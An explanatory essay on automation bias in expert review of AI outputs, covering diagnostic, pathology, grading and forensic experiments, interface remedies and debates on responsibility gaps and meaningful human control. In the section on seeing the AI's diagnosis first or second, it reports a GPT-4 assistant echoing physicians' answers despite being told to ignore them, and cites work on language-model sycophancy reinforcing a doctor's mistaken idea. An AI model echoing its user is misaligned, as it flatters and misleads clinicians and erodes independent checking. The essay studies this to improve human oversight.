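In a trial that NEJM AI published in 2026, researchers deliberately inserted errors into a real AI system's advice. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, while the other half received recommendations with errors in three of the cases. Consulting the recommendations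 was optional, and about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The flawed advice contained errors in three of the six cases. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the drop on the cases with errors was probably close to 28 points.

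The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the difference came from bad advice misleading one group and how much from good advice helping the other. Sánchez adds that it had no untrained group either. Training may therefore have helped these physicians a lot or hardly at all. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not make them immune to the AI's errors, even though they were free to ignore its advice.

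### Pathologists who averaged

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Two weeks later, they repeated the estimates with the help of real AI software, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Laboratories need this percentage before testing a tumour's DNA, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common test.

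The experts made 560 estimates with the AI. In 38 of them, or 7%, an expert who had been right at first followed a wrong AI answer across the 25% line, which determines what happens to the patient. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong at first followed a right AI answer across it. By this measure, the changes towards the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though the experts' estimates got closer to the truth on average, from about 14 percentage points away to about 12.

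The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Among cases in which a correct expert saw a wrong answer, the share who followed it must have been higher. But an expert who first says 24% may say 27% two weeks later without help from a machine. No group made both estimates unaided, so some of the 38 changes, and some of the 29, may be ordinary inconsistency.

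The experts' final estimates were close to a weighted average of their own first estimate (0.55) and the AI's (0.44). If an expert had first said 20% and the AI said 40%, these weights alone would give about 29%. They aren't directly comparable with the radiologists' weights, which apply to the strength of evidence rather than to percentages. Rosbach and colleagues call the AI's influence anchoring, but averaging is sensible when two estimates are equally good and independent, so the weight of 0.44 doesn't prove bias by itself. The experts also moved towards the AI, although less, when its estimate was further from the truth than their own first estimate, which is stronger evidence of bias.

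For half the images, a countdown gave the experts only ten seconds. The weight they gave to the AI rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. The AI led them across the line 19 times in each condition, but in those cases their answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With so few cases, this is only a hint that time pressure makes such errors larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, which protects them when it is wrong but makes them less accurate when it is right.

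### The same mistakes without seeing the machine

When a person gives the same wrong answer as the machine, they may have followed it, or the case may have misled both. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to check which had happened by running the AI in every consultation but hiding it in some.

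Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. The cases were deliberately difficult. In 140 consultations, an AI assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, it listened and produced diagnoses but did not show them to the doctor.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong and the doctors could see it, their first diagnosis matched the suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations, or 57%. When they couldn't see it, their first diagnosis matched it in 19 of 47, or 40%. This comparison suggests that the doctors would have made most of the 29 mistakes without seeing the suggestion. After adjustment, the match rate was 17 percentage points higher when the suggestion was visible, but the confidence interval ran from 3 points lower to 37 points higher, so this experiment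 can't establish that showing the suggestion caused any additional errors.

The hidden condition also shows that agreement between doctor and assistant is less reassuring than it seems. The assistant's main suggestion was right in 73 of those 120 consultations (61%). In the 66 where the doctor independently reached the same diagnosis, it was right in 47 (71%). Agreement therefore raised the chance of being right by only about ten percentage points. The doctor and the assistant were given the same misleading symptoms, so they often made the same mistake.

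The assistant did improve the doctors' results overall. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the adjusted share of consultations in which at least one was right rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. The improvement in their first diagnosis was too small to distinguish from chance. The benefit seemed greatest in the hardest cases, and in the easiest quarter the doctors did worse with the assistant. But the researchers defined the hardest cases as those that doctors without the assistant got wrong most often. Some of those doctors were unlucky, so another group of doctors would probably have done better on the same cases even without help.

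There are other reasons for caution. The doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, although they would in a real surgery, and at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. Cusacovich and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of the benefit in ordinary practice.

### Does it matter that the answer comes from AI?

People may follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine or simply because it is advice. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving people identical advice and changing only its supposed source.

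Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient. Some experts learned that a person had given the score, and others that an AI had. The researchers measured how far each expert's corrected mark still was from an objective rating.

When the score was too harsh, the gap remaining between the expert's mark and the fair mark was 22% larger under the AI label. For instance, if experts who thought a person had marked the work ended up 10 points from the fair mark, those who thought an AI had marked it would have ended up about 12 points away. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, so the results don't support a general claim that people correct AI less than they correct each other. In this experiment,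 the AI label disadvantaged students whose work had been scored too harshly, without detectably benefiting those whose work had been scored too leniently.

Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the difference in the harsh case to the experts' belief that the algorithm was more able and more responsible for the score. This explanation is less certain than the effect of the label, because the researchers assigned the labels at random but did not assign the beliefs.

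In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians who received wrong advice did about equally badly whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Part of what people call automation bias may therefore be an ordinary difficulty in rejecting advice from any credible source. If so, much of the problem would remain if a senior colleague gave the advice instead. But the colleague's mistakes would probably vary from case to case, whereas a hospital that uses one program everywhere will see the same mistake in every department.

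### Hazards missing from a list

An expert who grades a mammogram or marks an essay produces an answer that someone can compare with the machine's. Other expert work is open-ended. A safety engineer looking for ways a new system could hurt someone has no fixed set of answers, and she can't know when she has found every danger.

In a 2024 trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for their reasoning, against 74% for those with conventional resources only. GPT-4, now an old model, scored 92% alone, so the physicians who had access to it gained little of its advantage. Sánchez suggests a possible explanation, which the trial didn't test, that checking a full diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one, whereas a marked region on a scan is easy to check by looking at it.

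An engineer who checks every hazard on a machine's list can still miss one that the list omits. Suppose she is assessing a warehouse where robots move the goods. The software lists a failed sensor, a failed brake and a battery fire, and she examines each carefully. It doesn't list the cleaner who steps into an aisle just after the system has correctly registered it as empty. No part has failed in that accident, and reading a list of failed parts encourages her to think of other parts that could fail.

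Suppose the warehouse has 20 serious hazards, and she would find 14 of them (70%) without help. With the software, she accepts every real hazard on its list and then looks for the others. She may still find 70% of the unlisted hazards, or she may find only 40%. That drop would be about as large as the one among the breast-screening readers when the AI missed a cancer.

| Real hazards on the software's list | Total found if she still finds 70% of the others | Total found if she finds 40% of the others |
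|---|---|---|
| 14 | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 11.6 |

Even a short list of hazards from the software helps an analyst if she still searches as thoroughly as she would without it. If she searches less thoroughly because of it, a list with half of the hazards leaves the total number found the same as without the software, and a shorter list lowers it. The list must therefore be fairly complete before it makes up for its effect on her search.

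Even a good list changes which hazards she misses. In the first row, her assessment improves, with her total rising from 14 to 16.4. But she now misses an average of 3.6 of the six unlisted hazards, up from 1.8 when she works alone. All the hazards she still misses are ones the software did not list. If every warehouse operator uses the same software, their engineers will tend to miss the same hazards, and comparing their assessments will reveal less than it used to.

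The example assumes that unlisted hazards are no harder to find than the others. This favours the software, because whatever made it miss those hazards may make the engineer miss them too. The example also assumes that the list never gives her a new idea, which understates the software's benefit. An item about a blocked exit might remind her of the cleaner, in which case she would find more than 70% of the unlisted hazards. Which effect is larger depends on the software and the engineer, and counting the hazards in the final report won't show it. Someone would have to give engineers a system whose hazards are already known, and record separately how many listed and unlisted hazards they find.

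### Why some experiments find too much trust and others too little

The same reviewer can appear to trust the machine too much in one experiment and too little in another. Suppose she and the machine disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the machine is right in 80. She can't tell which 80, so she follows it 60% of the time, both when it is right and when it is wrong.

She then accepts 12 of the machine's 20 wrong answers and rejects 32 of its 80 right ones. An experiment that covered only the wrong answers would show serious over-reliance, and one that covered only the right answers would show serious under-reliance. Overall she gets 56 of the 100 right, compared with 20 if she had kept her own answers and 80 if she had accepted all of the machine's.

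What an experiment finds therefore depends partly on which of the machine's answers are wrong and what the researchers compare the results with.

| Experiment | Wrong answers from the machine | Comparison | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 50, after ten right ones | Right suggestions | Over-reliance, mixed with the loss of good advice |
| Trial of AI-trained physicians | 3 of 6, inserted on purpose | Error-free advice | Over-reliance, mixed with the loss of good advice |
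| Rosbach and colleagues | Those the software really made | The expert's own earlier estimate | Both, mixed with ordinary inconsistency |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Those the assistant really made | The same assistant, hidden | Over-reliance, apart from shared mistakes |
| Goulas and colleagues | All of them | The same score under a human label | Extra deference to AI, but not deference to advice in general |
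| Agarwal and colleagues | Those the software really made | The best use of both sources | Both |

Over-reliance is most likely to appear when researchers first give people a reason to trust the machine and then make it fail. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw ten correct suggestions in a row, and the physicians in the heart-sound experiment had heard that their AI was 96% accurate. A hospital can create the same situation by accident if it announces impressive test results and then installs an update that works badly on its own scanners.

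Under-reliance is more likely to appear when the machine is better than most of its users, when the experiment counts the good advice they reject, and when users form a firm view of their own. Rosbach's experts followed the AI across the 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 estimates, and they were generally reluctant to accept an answer that contradicted their first one, whether or not the AI was right.

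If the reviewer in the example is told to trust the machine more, she will reject fewer of its right answers but accept more of its wrong ones. Telling her to be more suspicious will do the reverse, just as a stricter criterion leads to fewer false queries but more missed errors. She can reduce both kinds of mistake about the machine's answers only by getting better at distinguishing the right ones from the wrong ones, which depends partly on when she sees the answer and what the screen shows beside it.

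## How the order of work and the display affect checking

A hospital can leave the software unchanged and still choose when radiologists see its answer, what appears beside that answer and how much work is needed to reject it.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test of cognitive forcing. They showed photographs of meals to 199 members of the public online, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and swap it for one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and gave figures for carbohydrate and flavour to explain its choice. In a quarter of the questions, its suggestion was wrong because it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate.

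In some versions of the task, the AI's suggestion and its explanation appeared straight away. In three others, people had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. One version had no AI.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion straight away picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With a forcing step the figure was 27%, and without any AI it was 49%. The forcing steps therefore prevented a little less than half of the loss in accuracy. The three forcing steps did not differ detectably.

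Over all the questions, however, people picked the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that people did slightly worse with forcing when the suggestion was right, at about 67% against 72%. That gap may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing increases the number of right answers only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five, and few hospitals would buy software that is wrong that often. They would need another reason to use forcing, such as a belief that following a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a right one.

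People tended to like and trust the AI less when they were better at resisting its mistakes. A hospital that asks its radiologists which design they prefer may therefore choose a less protective one. People who enjoy hard thinking also gained more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, the share of their answers that got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

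These 2021 results come from people with no special training who used a simulated AI. Experiments with doctors have been less encouraging. Judging first did not help the physicians who classified heart sounds. Romeo and Conti describe a 2023 experiment on medical diagnosis in which seeing the AI's answer first made doctors more accurate, but also made wrong answers more persuasive. Doctors who judged first sometimes held too firmly to their own answer and sometimes came to trust the AI too much, depending on whether it had agreed with them.

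### Seeing the AI's diagnosis first or second

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. Seventy American physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a specially configured version of GPT-4. They had to suggest diagnoses, give the evidence for and against each one, choose a final diagnosis and propose the next steps.

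One group saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. The other group wrote their answers first, using reference works and search engines but no AI. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, read its analysis and decided whether to revise.

The AI-first group scored 85% and the doctor-first group 82%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about 2 points in favour of doctor-first to 8 points in favour of AI-first, so the trial doesn't show which order is better overall. The doctor-first group had scored 75% before consulting the AI, and the AI alone scored 87%.

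The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval about 1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which affect the patient most directly. They also took slightly less time, 631 seconds per case compared with 688. The time difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

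The AI outscored the unaided doctors on these cases, so anything that drew doctors towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. Higher scores therefore don't show that seeing the AI first makes doctors better at checking it. To find out which order protects patients from the AI's mistakes, researchers would need to compare the two groups on cases where the AI is wrong.

An advantage of the doctor-first order is that it leaves a record of how doctors' answers changed after they consulted the AI. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In the AI-first group, nobody can tell which answers the AI improved and which it made worse.

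But in the doctor-first order, the AI often did not give an independent second opinion. It received the doctors' answers along with the case and tended to repeat them, even though it was instructed to ignore them. Everett and colleagues later examined 29 cases from each group. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the doctor-first cases, but in only 3% of the AI-first cases.

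*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns of a possible loop in which a doctor's mistaken idea steers the model, and the model's confident answer then seems to confirm the idea. One safeguard it suggests, as a hypothesis for others to test, is to record the doctor's and the model's opinions before either has access to the other's. A workstation could do this by saving the doctor's answer, running the model on the case without giving it that answer, and only then displaying both.

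### Recording the evidence before the comparison

Forensic examiners have a stricter version of judging first, called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner who uses it starts with only the mark from the crime scene. She notes the ridge endings and forks she can see, how clear each one is, and whether the mark is good enough to compare. She looks at the suspect's print only after she has done this. She can still change her notes, but the laboratory keeps the original version and a record of each change. The method is "linear" because she works from the mark to the print instead of going back and forth between them.

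Going back and forth between a mark and the suspect's print is risky because once a fingerprint examiner has seen a fork on the print, a smudge in the same place on the mark can start to look like a fork. Suppose a blurred mark has five unclear spots. A match at any one of them is three times as likely if the suspect left the mark as if someone else did, and the five spots are independent. If she identifies the features before seeing the print and all five match, the odds that the suspect left the mark rise by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. But if she would have read the smudges to fit any print in front of her, the five matches are not evidence and the odds should not change. Counting them as real matches would overstate the evidence by a factor of 243.

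The physicians in the heart-sound experiment recorded only a verdict and their confidence in it before they saw the AI's recommendation. The fingerprint examiner records the evidence for her verdict, so if she changes her mind, she has to say which feature she now sees differently. A radiologist could likewise mark and describe each finding before the software's score appears. This may protect her better than recording a category alone, but someone would have to test it.

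It would also help to record why the radiologist changes her mind. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms with AI and gave reasons for any changes. When they changed the category, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. The reason matters because a radiologist can go back and look at something she overlooked, whereas trusting the AI more gives her no new evidence about the patient.

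Sequential unmasking takes time, because the examiner has to write more notes and somebody has to withhold the suspect's print until she has finished. It can also fail if software does the first step. *Integrating AI Systems in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes the usual database search, in which software extracts the features of the mark. If the examiner sees those features before marking her own, her notes are no longer independent of the software.

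### A candidate's place in the list

The database search lists candidate prints with the most similar at the top, and the examiner compares the top candidates with the mark side by side. Dror and colleagues reported in 2012 that a candidate's position in such a list affected examiners' errors.

Examiners can't simply ignore a candidate's position on the list, because it carries some information. Suppose that in 100 searches, the person who left the mark is first on a list of 15 in 50 searches, lower down in 10, and missing from the database in 40. The first candidate has an even chance of being the right person, while each of the others has a chance of less than 1%. An examiner who has learned this from experience will expect to find a match at the top and nothing below it. She may therefore accept the first candidate when it is the wrong person with a similar print, or pass over the right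 person in twelfth place.

The examiner may also count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with the chest X-rays. The software put the candidate first because his print resembles the mark, and she then sees much of the same resemblance herself.

A laboratory could shuffle the candidates and hide their scores, but the examiner would lose the time that ranking saves. In the 100 searches above, an examiner who stops as soon as she finds a match makes about 735 comparisons with the ranked list and 1,080 with a shuffled one, or 47% more. If she has to record a decision on every candidate, she makes 1,500 comparisons, but she is much more likely to look properly at the twelfth candidate. Shuffling also leaves similar prints on the list, and a larger database is more likely to include a stranger whose print closely resembles the mark.

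### When explanations help

In the experiment with meals, the AI's explanations seldom helped people notice when it had reasoned badly, as explanations should. Everyone who saw the AI's suggestions also saw its explanations, including the people who picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong. The screen also listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so a careful reader could have noticed that the rice, for instance, was missing from the list.

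Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies and likewise found that explanations may make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. In one study, radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the software. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. Overall, though, the groups did not differ significantly. In other studies, complicated explanations added to people's mental workload, very simple ones left them most vulnerable to wrong advice, and a choice of several kinds of explanation did not help them detect wrong advice.

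Explanations can increase acceptance of wrong outputs because people may treat them as a sign of competence. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people form a general impression of how good the AI is and seldom examine each explanation. An explanation then makes wrong outputs as convincing as right ones.

An explanation is most likely to help when checking it takes much less work than doing the task again. Suppose software flags a payment because the supplier's contract expired in March. If the explanation links to the clause with the expiry date, an auditor can check it in a minute, while reading the whole contract would take her twenty. If the explanation is that the payment is "unusual for this type of supplier", she would have to repeat the analysis to judge whether that is true. With forty payments to check before lunch, she will probably accept the explanation without checking it.

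In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a physician caught the AI's false claim that a patient had a fever. The case notes gave a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), which is below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F (38 °C). The claim was easy to check because it was specific and the evidence against it was in the notes.

Even a very good explanation covers only the evidence the software used. The auditor can confirm that the contract gives March as its end date and still not know that an amendment forty pages later extends it to December. When the software misses something, there is usually no explanation to check. A heatmap will not highlight a tumour the software did not detect, so a radiologist who reads only the explanations will miss it too.

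### A traffic light beside the answer

A screen can also show the reviewer how much to trust each answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this approach on 72 physicians trained in AI (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 2026 preprint). In an earlier trial, such training had not been enough to protect physicians from flawed AI advice.

The physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an estimate of the recommendation's accuracy, shown with a coloured traffic light. The estimate was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

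The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the interval includes both trivial and large improvements. If all of the improvement came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points on those cases.

The trial can't separate the effects of the two kinds of information, because the same physicians received both. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because it can differ from case to case. ChatGPT's general accuracy is the same number for every answer, right or wrong, so it can only make a physician more or less suspicious of all of them.

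A light based on other models may also be more useful than the AI's own confidence estimate. In one version of the meal experiment, the screen showed the AI's confidence whenever it was low. People did no better with this message than with the explanation alone.

The light will sometimes be wrong too, and the trial may understate this problem. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to share them. ChatGPT's own mistakes may be harder for those models to detect, because language models learn from similar texts and can pick up the same errors. If all four make the same mistake about a rare disease, the light will turn green beside the wrong diagnosis.

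How much harm this does depends on how the reviewer treats green lights. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and she catches 30 of those errors (60%) without the light. With the light, she examines red cases more closely and catches 80% of the errors among them. The table shows how many of the 50 errors she catches in total with the light.

| | She still catches 60% of the errors under green lights | She catches only 20% of the errors under green lights |
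|---|---|---|
| Light is red for 80% of errors | 38 | 34 |
| Light is red for 40% of errors | 34 | 22 |

Even the poor light helps if she checks the green cases as carefully as before. If she relaxes as much as in the last column, the light has to be red for at least two-thirds of the errors, or she will catch fewer than she did without it. She is also unlikely to find out that the light is failing, because the errors it misses are in the green cases, which she no longer checks properly.

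False red lights waste her time and may lead her to reject good advice. If the light is red for 10% of the 950 correct outputs, she will spend extra time on 95 cases where nothing is wrong. A hospital should therefore test the light on real mistakes made by its own AI, and keep checking a random sample of the green cases afterwards.

### The effort of disagreeing

Accepting an output often takes one click, while rejecting it means more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this difference with 2,784 paid online workers. For each of ten tables from company reports, participants checked a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Some participants only had to mark each figure as right or wrong, while the others also had to type the correct figure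 when they marked one as wrong.

People who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more of the wrong figures, but they rejected fewer of the right ones. Overall, they judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for people who didn't have to type. This small difference disappeared when the researchers took account of people's backgrounds, attitudes to AI and time spent.

In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have made people's criterion stricter without making them any better at telling wrong figures from right ones.

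A manager who looks only at overall accuracy could therefore miss the danger. Suppose 20 of 1,000 draft radiology reports are wrong. Radiologists who can query a report with a click catch 16 of the wrong reports but also query 50 correct ones. If they have to type a correction instead, they catch 14 and query 30 correct ones. Their accuracy rises from 94.6% to 96.4%, but two more patients receive a wrong report.

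Beck and colleagues suggest dividing the work, so that one group judges whether each output is right and another corrects the outputs the first group flags. Flagging an output then takes no more effort than accepting it. A radiologist, for example, could press a button marked "doubtful" to send the draft to a colleague. The main drawback is the time this takes the colleague. There would probably also be more false alarms, because having to make the corrections themselves discourages people from flagging some outputs that are right.

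Two other changes made no meaningful difference to how well people did: offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth, and making the first three figures all right instead of all wrong.

The kind of error mattered far more. People caught 82% of the figures with a slip such as two confused digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. Changing the screen is unlikely to help much when reviewers don't know enough to recognise the error.

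People who had been more sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This doesn't show that a hospital should make its radiologists more sceptical, because the researchers did not assign these attitudes and something else about the sceptics may explain their results. Also, only the last seven figures counted towards the results, and four of them were wrong. Suspicion is much more useful with that many errors than it would be with software that is right 98% of the time.

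Reviewers may also check more if they know that the AI can make mistakes. Romeo and Conti describe a 2023 experiment on personnel selection in which people checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly when they knew this, but stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. People who checked more thoroughly made more accurate decisions.

### The remedies compared

The figure for shuffled lists comes from the invented example above, and the other figures come from the experiments.

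| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the output | Buçinca and colleagues: people followed 48% of wrong suggestions instead of 64% with a forcing step. Everett and colleagues: no clear overall difference between the two orders | Time for an unaided judgement; people like the most protective designs least | No benefit in the heart-sound experiment; an AI that sees the person's answer may repeat it |
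| Record features before the comparison | The argument that evidence must be independent to count separately | More notes, and someone to withhold the comparison material | The examiner sees the software's features first |
| Shuffle a ranked list | Dror and colleagues: position affected examiners' errors | 47% more comparisons | Similar prints from strangers stay on the list |
| Explain the output | Romeo and Conti: often not enough to improve accuracy | Reading time and mental effort | Can make wrong outputs more convincing; doesn't reveal what the software missed |
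| Show an accuracy figure and a traffic light | Qazi and colleagues: scores 7.6 points higher | Running three more models on each case | A green light beside a wrong output |
| Make objecting as easy as accepting | Beck and colleagues: having to type a correction reduced both corrections and false alarms | A second person to make the corrections | More false alarms; doesn't supply missing knowledge |

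## When a reviewer can fairly be held responsible

A radiologist rarely chooses when the software's answer appears on her screen or how much work it takes to reject it. If she misses a cancer while using a badly designed workstation, her name is still on the report, and the patient can reasonably ask her to explain. Blaming her goes further, because it implies that she did something wrong.

### Knowledge and control

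Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for an action only if she knows enough about what she is doing and has enough control over it. Kiener (2025) calls these the epistemic condition and the control condition in *AI and Responsibility*. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control. A nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle controls the syringe but doesn't know what is in it.

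Neither excuse works if the person could easily have avoided needing it. The nurse is to blame if the label was smudged and she didn't check it. A driver who falls asleep can't steer, but people blame him for setting out exhausted. They would blame him less if his employer had made him drive a double shift.

A reviewer seems to meet both conditions, since she can see the mammogram and overrule the software. But she may not know which cancers the software tends to miss, and she may have only half a minute for each case. Experiments have also shown that attentive experts often follow the software when it is wrong. If most competent radiologists would make the same mistake in the same circumstances, it is hard to blame one radiologist for it.

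The way she works with the software can further reduce her control. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that simply gave them answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the answers later went wrong, this reliance made even obvious errors harder to detect. Someone other than the reviewer usually decides which kind of system she gets.

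Two radiologists can press the same button and deserve different judgements. One has plenty of time, knows that the software is weak on dense breast tissue, and signs without opening the second view. The other has thirty seconds and a queue of 400 mammograms, and has not been warned about the weakness.

### Harm with nobody to blame

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody meets both conditions for responsibility. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines how responsibility is divided. If a man burns down his house with a candle that works normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division is fair because the owner knows what a candle does and can therefore control it.

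Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that learns, because its behaviour comes from examples and its programmers can't tell what it has learned by reading the numbers inside it. If it goes on learning in use, it also changes after they have finished building it. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

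One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung-cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made it err towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. Matthias could find nobody to blame when it wrongly diagnoses a healthy patient with cancer. He considered having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but dismissed the idea in a footnote. The program was meant for places without a pathologist, and he thought nobody would need it if an expert were available.

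Twenty-two years later, hospitals usually use such software alongside experts, an arrangement Matthias dismissed. It closes the responsibility gap only if the expert can actually verify the result. Matthias thought supervision was impossible when a machine works too fast for its supervisor to follow or has information she lacks.

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Himmelreich (2019) argues that superiors can be responsible for harm done by autonomous weapons, which choose their targets without a person's approval, because they are in command. He rejects the assumption, needed for the argument that there is a gap, that commanders have no control over whether these weapons inflict harm. The head of a screening service who puts software into use, and can withdraw it, is in a similar position, so his argument supports holding the radiologist's superior responsible rather than the radiologist.

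Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that existing practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Kiener thinks there is too much responsibility rather than too little, because many people are responsible for the harm an AI system causes.

Matthias's argument is much stronger for single outputs than for decisions about thousands of them. He thought that statistics about a machine's performance don't help to assign responsibility, since they don't rule out errors. But suppose a manager knows that the software leaves six of every 60 cancers unmarked, and that his radiologists find four of those six when they read 50 mammograms an hour but only two when they read 100. He can predict that doubling the pace will mean two more missed cancers for every 60, though not which women will be affected. Because he knows this and controls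 the pace, he is answerable for those two additional missed cancers.

Sometimes the software and the radiologist will both miss a cancer even though everyone did their work well, and nobody will be to blame. This already happens when two careful radiologists work without software. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people should sometimes welcome a gap in responsibility. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and leaving them to a machine can spare people the guilt. This argument may apply to choosing which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed, but it applies less well to a missed cancer, because asking who could have prevented the miss may help the service prevent the next one.

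### Meaningful human control

It would be better to design the work so that somebody can fairly answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to say what this requires. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners supported the idea although nobody had defined it in detail.

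They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough. She may control a part of the process that matters little, or have too little information to do more than press a button when a light comes on. She may also be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or misunderstand what the system can do. They propose two necessary conditions instead.

The first condition, tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, a screening service may want to take extra care with women who have a strong family history of breast cancer. If the software has no information about family history and sends these women to one hurried reader like everybody else, the service's reason makes no difference to what happens. If the booking system sends them to two readers, the reason does make a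 difference, even though nobody intervenes in the individual case.

The second condition is tracing. An outcome must be traceable to at least one person, in design or in use, who understood what the system could do and that others could rightly hold them responsible for their part in it. Tracing fails if the engineers assume that the radiologists will catch errors, the radiologists assume that the engineers have tested for them, and the manager assumes that the two groups have dealt with them.

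The four conditions of effective oversight describe one overseer, whereas tracking and tracing apply to the whole arrangement and so are better at exposing a manager's bad decision. But tracking is hard to apply when people's reasons conflict. A manager who wants fewer recalls and a radiologist who wants fewer missed cancers can't both have the threshold they prefer, and tracking doesn't settle whose reasons should take priority. Tracing requires only one suitable person, so a service could satisfy it by training the radiologist thoroughly and leaving everyone above her ignorant.

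### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people may blame the nearest person even if she had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on its operator.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

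Nothing in the control room showed that those valves were closed. The operators also couldn't read the level of cooling water directly and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

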